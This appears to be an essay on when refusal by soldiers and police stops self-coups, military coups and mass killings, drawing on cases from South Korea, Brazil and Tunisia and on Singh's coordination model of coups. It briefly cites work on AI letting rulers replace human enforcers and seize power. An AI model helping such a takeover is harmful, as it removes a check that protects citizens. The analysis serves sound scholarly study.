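# Seizing power, keeping power and committing atrocities: what refusal by soldiers and police can stop

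## What rulers need soldiers and police for, and what refusal can stop

Rulers depend on other people to use force for them, since no ruler can arrest a parliament, clear a square of protesters or empty a province of its inhabitants alone. Enforcers are the soldiers, police officers and security agents who carry out a ruler's coercive orders. Because each of them can refuse, political writers have long treated the need for their obedience as a limit on even a dictator's power. How strong that limit is depends on what the ruler wants done. Rulers have used enforcers to take power unlawfully, to hold it against challengers and to kill civilians on a large scale, and an army that would refuse one of these jobs may readily do another.

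### The claim that even dictators need people who obey

Writers have long argued that rulers depend on obedience, but the best-known of them disagree about whose obedience matters. In *The Discourse of Voluntary Servitude*, the sixteenth-century French writer Étienne de la Boétie argued that four or five accomplices keep a tyrant in place, together with six hundred people who profit under them and six thousand more under those. He denied that cavalry and infantry do. The philosopher David Hume wrote in *Of the First Principles of Government* that a Roman emperor could drive his ordinary subjects "like brute beasts", but had to lead his guards, the praetorian bands, "like men, by their opinion". In *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle*, Gene Sharp (1990) argued that rulers draw their authority, labour, skills, money and means of punishment from the whole population, and lose power if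 enough people withhold these for long enough. Hannah Arendt (1969) argued in *Reflections on Violence* that a government's huge advantage in weapons lasts only while its army and police are willing to use them.

Hume's version gives the emperor's subjects very little protection. The guards' opinion restrains the emperor only when they object to what he does, and Hume plainly supposes that they might not object to cruelty towards everyone else.

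The AI company Anthropic makes this claim in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how its model Claude should behave. It argues that people who wanted to seize or entrench power illegitimately have needed soldiers, officials and citizens to cooperate, and that enough refusals could stop them. Anthropic wants Claude to refuse to help with such power grabs, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters.

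That short passage contains three separate claims: that refusal can stop a seizure of power, that it can end a regime that already has power, and that it limits killing. Sharp and Arendt mostly had the second in mind. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, relies on the third in *The Adolescence of Technology* when he writes that autocracies can be only so repressive while they need humans to carry out their orders, because humans often have limits to their inhumanity. The political scientist David Pion-Berlin (2022) also relies on it in *Military Dissent and Protest* when he observes that military disobedience can save lives.

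All three could be true, but evidence for one is weak evidence for the others. When an army stands by while a dictator falls, we learn that it would not fight for him in his capital, but we learn little about what it would have done to villagers in a distant province.

The question matters more now because machines may replace enforcers. Arendt made an exception for robot soldiers, which might let one man at a button destroy whomever he pleased. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025) and *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) both present AI as a way for rulers to escape their dependence on human forces. How much people would lose depends on how much human refusal protects them now, which may differ from role to role.

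### Three roles

| Role | Typical order | Time span | What counts as success for the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking power | Close the parliament, arrest its leaders, occupy the broadcaster | Hours or days | The attempt fails and the existing government order survives |
| Keeping power | Clear the square, break the strike, fire if the crowd stays | Days to months, with the decisive order often coming late | The ruler leaves office |
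| Mass killing | Round up, shoot, deport or starve a population | Often months or years, through many separate orders | People survive who would otherwise have died |

A seizure of power can be a self-coup or a military coup. In a self-coup, a sitting leader rapidly and illegally tries to keep or extend power, usually by disabling the legislature or the courts. In a military coup, officers openly and illegally try to remove the sitting leader. Whose orders soldiers have to refuse depends on the type of coup. They stop a self-coup by disobeying the head of state and a military coup by disobeying the plotters, who may be their own commanders.

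Some writers use the word "self-coup" more broadly. In the interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, said that a head of state can also carry out an "executive coup" gradually, by filling courts and legislatures with loyalists. He gave Venezuela as the clearest example. The narrower meaning is more useful here because a slow capture of the courts may never involve giving soldiers an order they could refuse. Judges, legislators and civil servants are best placed to resist it.

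An army's refusal to act can have the most effect when a ruler needs the army to keep power. Pion-Berlin, Esparza and Grisham (2014) describe the usual sequence in *Staying Quartered*. A huge and mostly peaceful uprising overwhelms the police, the leader asks the army for help, and the army either helps or stays in barracks. Soldiers who stay in barracks do not try to govern or threaten anyone. If the leader then falls, their refusal has worked as a check in the sense intended here, even if the next government is no better.

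Mass killing means the intentional killing of at least 1,000 civilians by government-led or government-directed forces in one sustained event. A self-coup generally either succeeds or fails, but a mass killing can be partly stopped, for example if it kills half as many people as its planners intended.

Crackdowns on protest involve two of the roles, because soldiers who fire into a crowd are both defending a ruler and killing civilians. It helps to consider the ruler's survival and the death toll separately, since troops may save a ruler just by being present, or kill hundreds of people for a ruler who falls anyway.

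An invented case shows how an army that refuses to help a ruler seize power can still help him keep it and commit atrocities. The president of a republic loses his majority and orders the army to lock the parliament building. The chief of staff tells him that the order is illegal, the capital garrison stays in barracks, and by evening the president has given up. Three years later, after he has won a fair election, a rise in bread prices brings crowds into the capital and the police give way. The same chief of staff sends in the same garrison, because the president holds a lawful mandate and the general regards the crowd as a mob. Soldiers hold the ministries for two weeks, the crowd thins out, and the president stays in office. The following year, rebels ambush a convoy in a border province whose people speak another language, and the president orders the army to clear the villages. Three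 companies refuse. Their colonel sends them to guard a railway and brings up three others, which clear the villages, and four thousand villagers die.

Everyone in this story acted in character throughout. The general had a firm idea of his duty, which extended to parliament but not to the villagers. Someone who knew only about the first episode would call his army a safeguard against tyranny and badly misjudge what it might do next.

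### What refusal looks like

Refusal means deliberately failing to carry out an order, whether by open disobedience, stalling, desertion or staying in barracks. A battalion that runs out of fuel before reaching the capital has refused only if it ran out on purpose.

Pion-Berlin and colleagues place military insubordination on a spectrum with coups at one end. Less extreme forms include officers rebelling against their own commanders without seizing power, and armies vetoing policies or issuing threats behind the scenes. An army that stays in its barracks is much more restrained than any of these. A coup goes beyond refusal because the officers overthrow the ruler themselves instead of letting others do it. The political scientist Jack Paine builds a model of dictators and their armies on this difference.

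Individual soldiers have fewer options than armies do. An article from the University of Notre Dame (2021) classifies these options using the economist Albert Hirschman's terms. "Exit" includes going absent without leave and conscientious objection, while "voice" includes mutiny and petitions. Exit may keep a soldier from taking part in wrongdoing but let somebody more willing fill the vacancy. Voice is more likely to spread to other soldiers, though a petition is a refusal only if its signatories also stop obeying.

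Senior officers can often resist without disobeying anyone. Risa Brooks and Pion-Berlin (2022), in *Slow Rolls, Shoulder-Taps, and Coups*, sort their methods into four groups:

- public statements and lobbying, which raise the political cost of a policy;
- delay, concealment and obstruction inside the bureaucracy;
- control over troops and weapons, which officers can use or withhold;
- efforts to build opposition within the military itself.

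Much of this refusal happens before a ruler has given any order. In June 2020 President Donald Trump suggested sending active-duty troops to confront protests in the United States. His defence secretary, Mark Esper, and the country's top general, Mark Milley, raised their concerns with lawmakers, Esper voiced doubts publicly, and Trump backed down. In Tunisia during the Arab Spring, the army would only protect infrastructure and carry out its constitutional tasks. Brooks and Pion-Berlin find that neither leader appears to have given an explicit order to use force that the military then openly defied. Some scholars therefore classed the Tunisian army as loyal, but Brooks and Pion-Berlin reject that reading.

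Soldiers and police can check a ruler in two ways. They may refuse an order, or the ruler may decide not to give it because they would probably disobey, which is called anticipated refusal. Anticipated refusal may well be more common, since few rulers want to reveal that their army disobeys them, but it is much harder to establish, because a ruler who holds back might instead be afraid of voters, courts or foreign lenders. The case for it is good when there is evidence that the ruler sounded out the commanders, got a discouraging answer and then dropped the plan. Without such evidence, almost any massacre that did not happen could be attributed to anticipated refusal.

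Soldiers can also look more obedient in the historical record than they were, because a ruler who doubts that one brigade will obey may give the order to another. Historians then find that everyone who received the order carried it out.

### Four questions for each role

Four questions help to show what a refusal achieved, or could have achieved:

1. Whose refusal counts: that of commanders, whole units or individuals?
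2. How many of them must refuse?
3. How easily can the ruler replace them?
4. What would have happened if they had obeyed?

In the invented republic, the chief of staff's refusal kept an entire garrison at home, while the refusal of three companies removed only those companies. Rank clearly matters, and Brooks and Pion-Berlin treat military leaders as the central figures in dissent, while granting that lower-ranking officers can resist too. The lower ranks can also influence whether their leaders refuse. Officers care a great deal about holding their institution together, as Pion-Berlin and colleagues stress, so a commander who expects some of his officers to resist, perhaps with arms, has a strong reason to refuse on behalf of all of them. Reluctance that would achieve nothing in one lieutenant can therefore have a large effect when it is common enough that the general staff has to plan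 around it.

How many soldiers must refuse depends on what happens when soldiers do nothing. A ruler facing an uprising loses his last defence if the army stays passive, but during a coup the same passivity may let the plotters take the country. Davidson told Filan that a small part of the military can take over if it makes everyone else believe it has already won, because soldiers who privately dislike the new leader will not risk opposing him alone. Stopping such a coup therefore requires people to resist visibly. Killing unarmed villagers may take only a small part of an army, so a ruler who can find enough willing soldiers can do it even if a large majority would refuse.

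Rulers can replace enforcers who refuse with other people, other units or another method, which is called substitution. Sharp had confidence in non-cooperation, but he acknowledged that rulers often keep the loyalty of one part of the population and can use loyal police and soldiers to punish the rest. He therefore insisted that disobedience must be widespread and must continue despite repression. Changing the method can reduce the number of willing people required. Soldiers can enforce a blockade or fire artillery without looking at their victims, and Arendt noted that violence can work without large numbers of people, up to a point, because it relies on instruments. Substitution is also easier when rulers have more time. A president who must control parliament by morning has to use whichever troops are nearby, while the organisers of a year-long campaign can dismiss reluctant enforcers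 and recruit volunteers.

The hardest thing to know is what would have happened if the soldiers and police had obeyed. When a ruler falls after an army refuses orders, the refusal may not have caused the fall. On Arendt's account, obedience follows opinion, so soldiers stop obeying when a government has already lost its support, and some governments without support survive for years only because nobody challenges them. If she is right, a refusal in the capital may be as much a sign of collapse as a cause of it. Soldiers who want to end up on the winning side will also tend to refuse late, when the ruler might have fallen anyway. For mass killing, estimating how many lives a refusal saved requires a comparison with a death toll that nobody observed, and the estimate has to allow for others doing the killing instead. The three companies that refused in the border province avoided committing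 a crime themselves, but they saved hardly anyone if their replacements carried out the killing the next morning.

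## Power grabs by sitting leaders and the soldiers asked to back them

Most self-coups succeed, but soldiers have stopped some by refusing to take part. A president who wants to shut down parliament has one big advantage over any other plotter, because soldiers already take his orders. But the plan is illegal and he has only hours to carry it out, so a self-coup is a natural place to look for refusals that stop a seizure of power.

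### How a self-coup unfolds

A sitting leader who grabs power is usually trying to remove a particular obstacle. In *The Trump Self-Coup Attempt*, Pion-Berlin, Bruneau and Goetze (2022) compared nine attempts in at least nominally democratic countries and found that every leader was in trouble with legislators, judges or voters. In 1992 Alberto Fujimori, whose party held only a handful of seats in Peru's congress, demanded sweeping decree powers against terrorism. Congress resisted, so he dissolved it and the courts.

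A sitting leader begins a power grab by announcing to the public, often by decree, that the legislature no longer has any authority. The announcement also gives officers an order that looks lawful, at least at first. John Joseph Chin and Joe Wright, writing in Asia Times (2024), found that only a quarter of self-coup attempts in democracies involved a formal state of emergency.

Next, the leader needs troops at the parliament before its members arrive, because if they meet, they can vote against him. In Lima the army surrounded the congress building with tanks and kept the lawmakers out. Arresting the speaker and the party leaders serves the same purpose, but someone has to find them first, so intelligence services tend to get this job.

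Over the next few hours, commanders decide whether to obey. The order passes from the president to the defence minister, to a commander and then to a battalion, and anyone along the way can pass it on, question it or delay it. Delay hurts the leader of a self-coup more than the plotters in a military coup, who may win if most soldiers merely wait. It can be enough to defeat him if somebody uses the time to oppose him. For example, if the soldiers he sends to parliament stay in their trucks, the members can walk in and vote.

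### What nine cases can show

Pion-Berlin and colleagues started from a register of 943 coups and self-coups compiled by the Cline Center, a research institute at the University of Illinois, and identified 31 self-coups. Under dictatorships, 18 of 21 succeeded, compared with only 2 of 7 in presidential democracies and both attempts in parliamentary democracies. They concluded that military backing separates successful self-coups from failed ones.

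The breakdown by type of regime adds up to 33 cases, not 31. The register ended in 2019 at the time, so the two extra cases are probably El Salvador in 2020 and the United States in 2021. The breakdown also implies four successes among the nine democratic cases, but the paper's own list of nine such cases contains only three. Gambia is probably the source of the mismatch. Without it, the list has exactly seven presidential democracies, two of them successes (Uruguay and Peru), which matches the breakdown. The breakdown therefore seems to count Gambia as a dictatorship and to include a second parliamentary success, alongside Pakistan, that is missing from the list.

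This doesn't weaken the argument much, but it shows how few cases there are. The claim about military backing rests on the nine listed cases, since the paper doesn't report what armies did in the rest.

| Case | What the army did | Result | What else happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan 1958 | Supported the president | Success | The army removed him within three weeks |
| Uruguay 1973 | Supported the president | Success | The army removed him in 1976 |
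| Peru 1992 | Supported the president | Success | A compliant congress replaced the old one |
| El Salvador 2020 | Supported the president | Failure | He backed down after a Supreme Court ruling |
| Guatemala 1993 | Refused support | Failure | He had feared impeachment over corruption |
| Indonesia 2001 | Refused support | Failure | Impeachment was already under way |
| Ecuador 2005 | Withdrew support | Failure | Congress had already voted to depose him |
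| Gambia 2016 | Refused support | Failure | Foreign troops forced him out |
| United States 2021 | Gave no support | Failure | Civilians, not soldiers, attacked Congress |

All three leaders who succeeded were among the four whose armies backed them. If backing made no difference, this pattern would occur by chance about once in 21 tries, so it probably isn't luck. But the evidence is weaker if Gambia and the United States are excluded, because the chance then rises to about one in nine. Those are the two cases where the effect of the army's refusal is hardest to separate from other causes.

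In Gambia, President Yahya Jammeh lost the election of December 2016, refused to concede and declared a state of emergency. The army would not back him. But Pion-Berlin and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a military intervention by West African states forced him from power. His own army's refusal may have made that intervention quicker or less bloody. No one knows whether the refusal would have removed him without foreign troops.

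In Ecuador, President Lucio Gutiérrez tried to remove the entire Supreme Court in March 2005, and congress voted to depose him a few weeks later. The military withdrew its support and escorted him out of the palace only after he refused to go. His attempt was already failing by then, and the officers may have been responding to that. A table that records "no military support" beside "failure" doesn't show whether the army caused a self-coup to fail or abandoned one that was already failing.

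El Salvador is the exception in the other direction, because the troops did everything the president asked and he still failed. In February 2020 Nayib Bukele walked into the legislature with about 50 heavily armed soldiers and police and gave its members a week to approve a security loan. He gave way a few days later without getting the loan, when the Supreme Court ruled that he had violated the constitution. This suggests that military backing is closer to a necessary condition than a sufficient one.

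Pakistan casts doubt on the cases counted as successes. President Iskander Mirza declared martial law on 7 October 1958 with the army's help, and General Ayub Khan deposed him on 27 October. By Pion-Berlin and colleagues' definition, a successful self-coup lets the president hold on to power, but Mirza held on for only twenty days. The army supported closing the assembly but not keeping Mirza in power.

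Pion-Berlin and colleagues class the storming of the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 as an attempted self-coup by President Trump. This is disputed, and they note that journalists, scholars and politicians have variously called it an insurrection, a mob invasion, a rebellion and a legitimate protest. Chin and Wright also count a self-coup attempt by Trump, but their reason is that he pressed local officials and Vice President Mike Pence to overturn the election result.

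It is hard to find an order that American soldiers refused. The closest candidate comes from Christopher Miller, the acting defence secretary, who testified that Trump told him to do whatever was necessary to protect the demonstrators. After damaging delays, the army authorised the National Guard to clear the Capitol, and on 12 January the country's most senior officers declared in a memorandum that Joe Biden would be inaugurated. Trump had reason to expect no help from the military. General Milley, who had resisted him over the protests of June 2020, said publicly that November that soldiers take no oath to "a king or a queen, a tyrant or a dictator". That may have deterred Trump from trying to use the military, but it makes the episode a poor test of what soldiers do when a president gives the order.

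### Bigger datasets, and a higher success rate

Researchers have since assembled longer lists. Goldsmith (2024), in *Power Grabs from the Top*, combined eight datasets with his own research to identify 147 self-coups between 1950 and 2022, and set aside another 90 candidates that did not fully meet his criteria. He observes that scholars disagree even about where and when self-coups have happened. Zhu (2024), in *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, counts only leaders who extended, or tried to extend, their time in office by unconstitutional means, and finds 83 cases since 1945, of which 64 succeeded.

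The sharpest contrast is with Chin and Wright, who record 46 self-coup attempts by democratically elected leaders since 1945 and report that more than four in five succeeded. Pion-Berlin and colleagues find that democratic leaders failed more often than not. The two teams count similar numbers of failures, with at most nine on Chin and Wright's list and five or six on the shorter one. They differ more on the number of successes. Chin and Wright include leaders who attacked opposition parties or interfered in elections, as well as those who closed a parliament.

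The low success rate in presidential democracies may owe a lot to a narrow definition that counts the dramatic attempts and misses others. This makes soldiers look like a weaker safeguard, because either armies went along with most of the additional self-coups or the leaders didn't need them. Chin and Wright think that most failures happen when military and party elites defect, but that overt military support is "not always decisive".

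These rates also leave out any leader who never tried because he expected his army to refuse.

### Why a professional army may obey

Sharan Grewal (2024) argues in *Why Militaries Support Presidential Coups* that an army that stays out of politics is often the greater risk when a president attempts a self-coup. Weaker, apolitical armies are more likely to help him than powerful, politicised ones, which are more likely to stage coups of their own.

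He gives two reasons. A neglected army is easy to win over, since a single cabinet post is a large gain for officers who have never had one. Officers who have accepted the rule that civilians command may also feel that refusing an elected president would itself be meddling in politics.

Grewal's main example is Tunisia. In July 2021 President Kais Saied froze parliament and dismissed the prime minister, and he later rewrote the constitution. Beforehand he had made a military doctor health minister, put the army in charge of the covid response, and promoted top officers to ranks rarely seen before. When he ordered the army to shut parliament, it did. A Tunisian general told Grewal that calling the order unconstitutional "would have been intervention into the political arena". Ten years earlier, the same army would do no more than protect infrastructure while a dictator fell. Its officers may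 have followed the same principle both times, since leaving politics to the politicians meant staying out of the streets in 2011 and obeying the president in 2021.

The armies that refused in Guatemala, Indonesia and Brazil, by contrast, had long histories of involvement in politics and fewer qualms about saying no to a president. Grewal's *Explaining Military Behavior During Self-Coups* treats the politicised army as one more group whose consent the leader needs.

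The argument explains Tunisia well, but not every case. The armies of Pakistan and Uruguay were about as politicised as armies get, yet both backed their leaders because they also wanted the legislature gone, so an army's power to refuse protects parliament only when the army objects. American generals, who prize their professionalism, gave Trump no support in 2021. They seem to have understood professionalism as loyalty to the constitution, whereas the Tunisian general understood it as deference to the commander-in-chief. Grewal therefore wants armies to have legal channels for testing a doubtful order, so that an officer who refuses can cite a judge's opinion as well as his own.

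### Seoul, December 2024

South Korea's is the best-documented recent attempt, because the night was televised and more than a year of trials followed. President Yoon Suk Yeol faced a parliament that the opposition had won by a landslide in April 2024. Ro, Croissant and Kuehn (2025) report in *The 2024 Self-Coup in South Korea* that planning for martial law had begun by March of that year, and that Yoon had put alumni of his high school into key posts in the military, police and intelligence service. Commanders of the chosen units met secretly with the defence minister, and sometimes with Yoon as well. A retired general recruited serving officers partly through his influence over promotions.

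The Australian Institute of International Affairs records that Yoon declared martial law at 22:27 on 3 December, under a decree that banned all political activity, including the National Assembly's. Special forces, troops of the Capital Defence Command, two military intelligence commands and the police went into action. *The April 4 Impeachment Ruling*, in which the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in 2025, shows what they were meant to do. Soldiers arrived at the Assembly by helicopter, and some broke windows to enter the main building. Yoon told the special warfare commander and others to break down the doors and drag out the people inside. He called the national police chief six times, and the chief ordered a complete blockade. The defence minister had the counterintelligence commander locate 14 people for possible arrest, including the speaker and the party leaders.

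Some officers balked. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun of the Capital Defence Command testified that his commander ordered him to bring the lawmakers out, and that he, Cho, told reinforcements not to cross the bridge leading to the Assembly. Another colonel at the same command, Kim Moon-sang, held up the special forces' helicopters for about forty minutes because nobody would explain the purpose of the flight. Neither man mutinied, and Ro and colleagues stress that significant parts of the deployed units complied with unlawful orders and that the men in crucial commands were loyal to Yoon.

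Meanwhile the opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung, livestreamed himself rushing to parliament and called on citizens to defend it. Crowds came and blocked the soldiers, and lawmakers climbed walls to get past the police. 190 of the 300 members, including 18 from Yoon's party, reached the chamber and voted unanimously to end martial law. Yoon gave in about six hours after his announcement.

Accounts differ on why Yoon's attempt to impose martial law in South Korea failed. Ro and colleagues argue that it failed only because opposition parties and civil society resisted quickly and together. *Making Sense of South Korea's Senseless Martial Law Declaration* credits the military's self-restraint, describing it as seemingly the only thing in Yoon's way. The Constitutional Court credited both the resistance of citizens and the "passive performance of duties" by soldiers and police.

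The court's answer is the most convincing, because neither half would have worked alone. Unarmed civilians can block special forces only if the special forces decline to hurt them, and the forty-minute delay mattered only because lawmakers were climbing a wall to get in during that time. Events elsewhere that night support this. Soldiers from the same army also went to the National Election Commission, where no crowd had gathered and no vote was pending. There they followed orders, taking the buildings without trouble, confiscating the phones of the staff on duty and filming the computer systems.

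The memory of Gwangju may explain some of the restraint. South Korean troops killed pro-democracy demonstrators in the city in May 1980, and OPB's *Lessons from South Korea's martial law crisis* (2025) describes the shame that soldiers felt afterwards. Park Chan-dae, the opposition's floor leader, told parliament that May 1980 had saved December 2024. He was probably partly right, but the memory can't explain why so many officers of the same generation went along.

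If South Korea were added to the table above, the army's column would be hard to fill in. The top commanders supported the president, some of their subordinates stalled, and most units did at least part of what he ordered. Writing "supported" would make it a second El Salvador, where the power grab failed even though the army backed it, while "refused" would make it a clear case of soldiers stopping a power grab. A single entry per country hides the most useful information, which is how far down the chain of command an order gets before somebody stops it.

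One force, the Presidential Security Service, did stand by Yoon. For weeks after parliament impeached him, hundreds of its agents guarded him in his residence, and they turned back the first attempt to arrest him. They were enough to delay his arrest but too few to govern the country, and investigators and police detained him on 15 January 2025.

The courts have since punished obedience heavily, and the next Korean police chief whom a president calls with similar orders will have that in mind. In February 2026 the Seoul Central District Court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for leading an insurrection. *South Korean court sentences president to life in prison* (Lee and Cho, 2026) reports that his central offence was mobilising soldiers and police to seize the Assembly and detain political figures. The defence minister received 30 years, the national police chief 12 and the Seoul police chief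 10, according to Korean Law Demystified's 2026 account of the verdict. In July the Supreme Court upheld a separate seven-year term, partly for using the security service to resist arrest. *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (Kim, 2026) says that Yoon has appealed the life sentence. In September he was still in jail and facing several trials (The Korea Times, *Ex-President Yoon acquitted of perjury in appellate trial*, 2026).

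### Brazil, 2022 to 2023

In Brazil, the refusal came before any decree was issued. Jair Bolsonaro lost the presidential election of October 2022 to Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. That December, he and his defence minister presented the heads of the armed forces with a draft decree that would have used emergency powers to overturn the result.

Bolsonaro had appointed all three service chiefs, but two of them, General Marco Antônio Freire Gomes of the army and Carlos de Almeida Baptista Júnior of the air force, declined to back him. Baptista Júnior later testified that the navy's commander, Admiral Almir Garnier Santos, had put his forces at the president's disposal, which Garnier denied. Bolsonaro never issued the decree. On 8 January 2023, a week after Lula took office, thousands of Bolsonaro's supporters stormed the congress, the Supreme Court and the presidential palace. Many of them hoped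 the army would step in, but it did not. In September 2025 a panel of the Supreme Court convicted Bolsonaro of attempting a coup. It sentenced him to more than 27 years in prison and Garnier to 24.

Refusals by two of Brazil's three service chiefs were enough because one of them led the army, by far the largest service and the only one that could have held the capital and the big cities. Which services refused mattered more than how many. If the army had agreed and the other two had refused, events in Brazil that January might have gone very differently.

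It is less clear why the two men refused. Grewal counts Brazil's army among the politicised armies that feel free to turn a president down, but he also cites reports that pressure from the United States was decisive in convincing the generals. If those reports are right, the refusal depended partly on the United States, and the generals might have given a different answer to a president whom the US government liked better. The contrast with Tunisia fits this reading. After Saied's self-coup, the United States cut military aid slowly and only by half, which Grewal thinks was never enough to change the army's mind.

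### Takeovers that need few soldiers

All these attempts gave someone in uniform an order, or at least a plan, to consider. A patient leader can avoid that by using his party's majority to pass laws that give him more authority, stretching a lawful state of emergency, or calling a referendum for an assembly that will rewrite the constitution. Pion-Berlin and colleagues describe these methods, which the political scientist Nancy Bermeo calls executive aggrandisement. In Bolivia in 2017, President Evo Morales got permission to run for another term. Chin and Wright leave this case out of their data because the procedure was constitutional, even though it may have harmed democracy. Goldsmith accepts that self-coups, as he defines them, overlap with these slower takeovers.

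Each step of a slow takeover is backed by a vote or a court ruling. An officer who objected would be in a weaker position than the Tunisian general because he would be defying the legislature and the judges as well as the president.

A leader who expands his power gradually can also make soldiers less likely to refuse his orders later. Officers who refuse an illegal order need someone to tell them that it is illegal, and a leader who has replaced the judges controls what they are told. In 2020, for example, Bukele took soldiers into the legislature, and the Supreme Court made him back down. The next year his party won a huge majority, and on its first day the new legislature dismissed the judges of the court's constitutional chamber. Their replacements ruled that he could run for a second consecutive term, which lawyers had long understood the constitution to forbid, and he won it in 2024.

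## Military coups and the units that join, resist or wait

A president who closes parliament can send orders down the normal chain of command, but officers who want to overthrow a president usually control only a few units. Their success depends on what the rest of the armed forces do in the first day or two. Soldiers can therefore both attempt a coup and stop one. About half of all coup attempts since 1950 have failed, but this is not strong evidence that soldiers protect their countries from other soldiers. A unit may resist only because it expects the plotters to lose, and the ruler it saves may be a tyrant.

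### Why soldiers want to be on the winning side

In *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh draws on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants and a dataset of 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000. He argues that a coup is a coordination game, in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing" (quoted in Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*). A colonel who hears that tanks have surrounded the palace doesn't know how many other officers are in the plot. If he picks the losing side he may be shot, and if the army splits evenly his men may have to fight their own comrades.

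Singh closely studied seven coup attempts in Ghana. In *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, the historian Danny Orbach (2017) reports that most of the officers Singh interviewed said their political beliefs had little to do with which side they took. Self-interest and responsibility for their soldiers pushed them towards whoever seemed likely to win.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, an armoured brigade and an infantry regiment are stationed near the capital, and neither belongs to the plot. The brigade's officers would like the president to go, while the regiment's officers would rather keep him. Each cell gives the outcome's value to the brigade first and to the regiment second.

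| | Regiment joins the coup | Regiment defends the president |
|---|---|---|
| Brigade joins the coup | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Brigade defends the president | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Both units want to avoid ending up on opposite sides, which is worth 0 to each. There are two stable outcomes, both joining and both defending, because in either case neither unit gains by switching alone. If both join, for example, switching alone would take the regiment from 2 to 0 or the brigade from 3 to 0. Game theorists call this structure the battle of the sexes, and Singh builds his model on it. Each unit's preferences and weapons are the same in both outcomes, so which one occurs depends on what each unit expects the other to do.

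Let *p* be the regiment's estimate of the chance that the brigade will join. Joining is worth 2*p* to the regiment and defending is worth 3(1 − *p*), so the regiment joins if *p* is above 60 percent. The brigade dislikes the president, so it needs only a 40 percent chance that the regiment will join.

Suppose the regiment's colonel puts *p* at 40 percent. Joining is worth 0.8 to him and defending 1.8, so he defends. Then he hears on the radio that the whole army has gone over to the coup, and he raises *p* to 70 percent. Joining is now worth 1.4 and defending 0.9, so he joins a coup that he dislikes. The broadcast works partly because he knows that the brigade's commander heard it too. Singh therefore advises plotters, in effect, to announce that they have already won instead of broadcasting their grievances. He calls this "making a fact", according to a review in Australian Outlook.

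Capturing the leader can work even if the colonel's estimate stays at 40 percent. Once the president is detained, there is less to defend, so the value of a joint defence to the regiment might drop from 3 to 1. Defending is then worth 0.6, less than the 0.8 from joining. Something like this happened in Niger in July 2023. The presidential guard detained the elected president, Mohamed Bazoum, and the army's general staff endorsed the coup a day later, saying it wanted to avoid a deadly clash between the forces.

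Units can also stay in barracks and wait rather than join or resist a coup. This helps plotters who already hold the president and the palace. But if the plotters still have to storm a building, a unit that waits may cause the coup to fail.

### Grievances and guns

Grievances explain a good deal about why officers plot, but less about who wins. Singh argues that officers side with whichever side they expect their colleagues to support, so highly unpopular plotters can win and popular ones can lose. Some scholars have instead thought of a coup as a kind of armed election, which would mean that popular coups succeed and unpopular ones fail.

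The strategist Edward Luttwak treated a coup more like a battle, which the faster, stronger and more skilful side should win. Singh objects that both sides want to avoid wrecking the country they hope to rule, so they usually surrender or flee once they start losing. The political scientist Erica De Bruin found only a weak correlation between military strength and coup success, according to *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État*, a review of her book in The Strategy Bridge.

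Orbach accepts most of this but thinks Singh is too quick to dismiss beliefs. He also objects that seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from one country and that the data start in 1950. In February 1936, junior officers with more than a thousand soldiers occupied much of central Tokyo. The senior generals were divided and some undecided officers considered joining, but no one with influence could support the rebellion once the emperor ordered the army to put it down.

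In Germany on 20 July 1944, many officers at first believed the conspirators' assurances that the whole army had joined them. The claim lost credibility once Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, announced on the radio that Hitler was alive. Both sides assumed that soldiers devoted to Hitler would not turn against him.

These cases fit the coordination model better than Orbach allows. A Japanese officer who cared nothing for the emperor still had good reason to obey him, because he knew his colleagues believed the emperor should be obeyed. A principle that enough soldiers share can decide a coup even when many of them act out of self-interest. Spain's King Juan Carlos may have relied on this in February 1981, when he appeared on television in uniform to oppose a coup. Singh told WNYC Studios' *Breaking News Consumer's Handbook* that the broadcast defeated the coup. The shared principle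 need not be a good one, and in Germany it was loyalty to Hitler.

Orbach's other objection is more serious. The plotters in Turkey in July 2016 seized a major television station and broadcast to the nation, as Singh would recommend. But President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan was free and used a phone to address the country, the main opposition parties denounced the coup, and angry crowds surrounded the tanks. Singh's claim that street protests are unlikely to stop a coup looks too strong now that plotters can't silence everyone else.

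### Half of all attempts, and two very different halves

Counts of coups vary with the definition, but the share that fails varies much less. The latest release of the Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* covers 1945 to early 2026 and lists 472 coups that succeeded, 408 that failed and 281 conspiracies that never led to an attempt. It includes self-coups and other kinds as well as military ones. Of the coups attempted, 46 percent failed.

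Powell and Thyne list coup attempts since 1950 and count one as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. They last updated the list in August 2026 and have announced substantial revisions. *Coups and Regimes* tabulates a slightly earlier version, with 491 attempts, of which 245 succeeded. Plotters in Africa have recently succeeded more often, in 11 of 16 attempts between 2020 and December 2025, according to allAfrica's *Coup Contagion?*.

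A coup failure rate that excludes conspiracies can miss plots that refusal helped to stop. In 2024 the Cline Center reclassified the Brazilian plot of December 2022 from an attempted coup to a conspiracy. This removed it from the failure rate, although the refusal of two service chiefs had helped to stop it.

Coup plotters at the top also succeed far more often than everyone else. Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021), in *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy*, identified 477 military coup attempts between 1950 and 2017, of which 229 succeeded. They separated "elite officers", such as defence ministers, chiefs of staff and members of a ruling junta, from "combat officers", who have no share in political power and mostly hold middle or lower ranks. Elite officers succeeded in 76.4 percent of their attempts (about 146 of 191) and combat officers in 29 percent (about 83 of 286).

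This scheme classifies coups more by their leaders' political position than by rank. The coup that Colonel Gamal Abdel Nasser led in Egypt in 1952 counts as a combat officers' coup, even though a general took part. His 1954 coup counts as an elite coup because he belonged to the junta by then.

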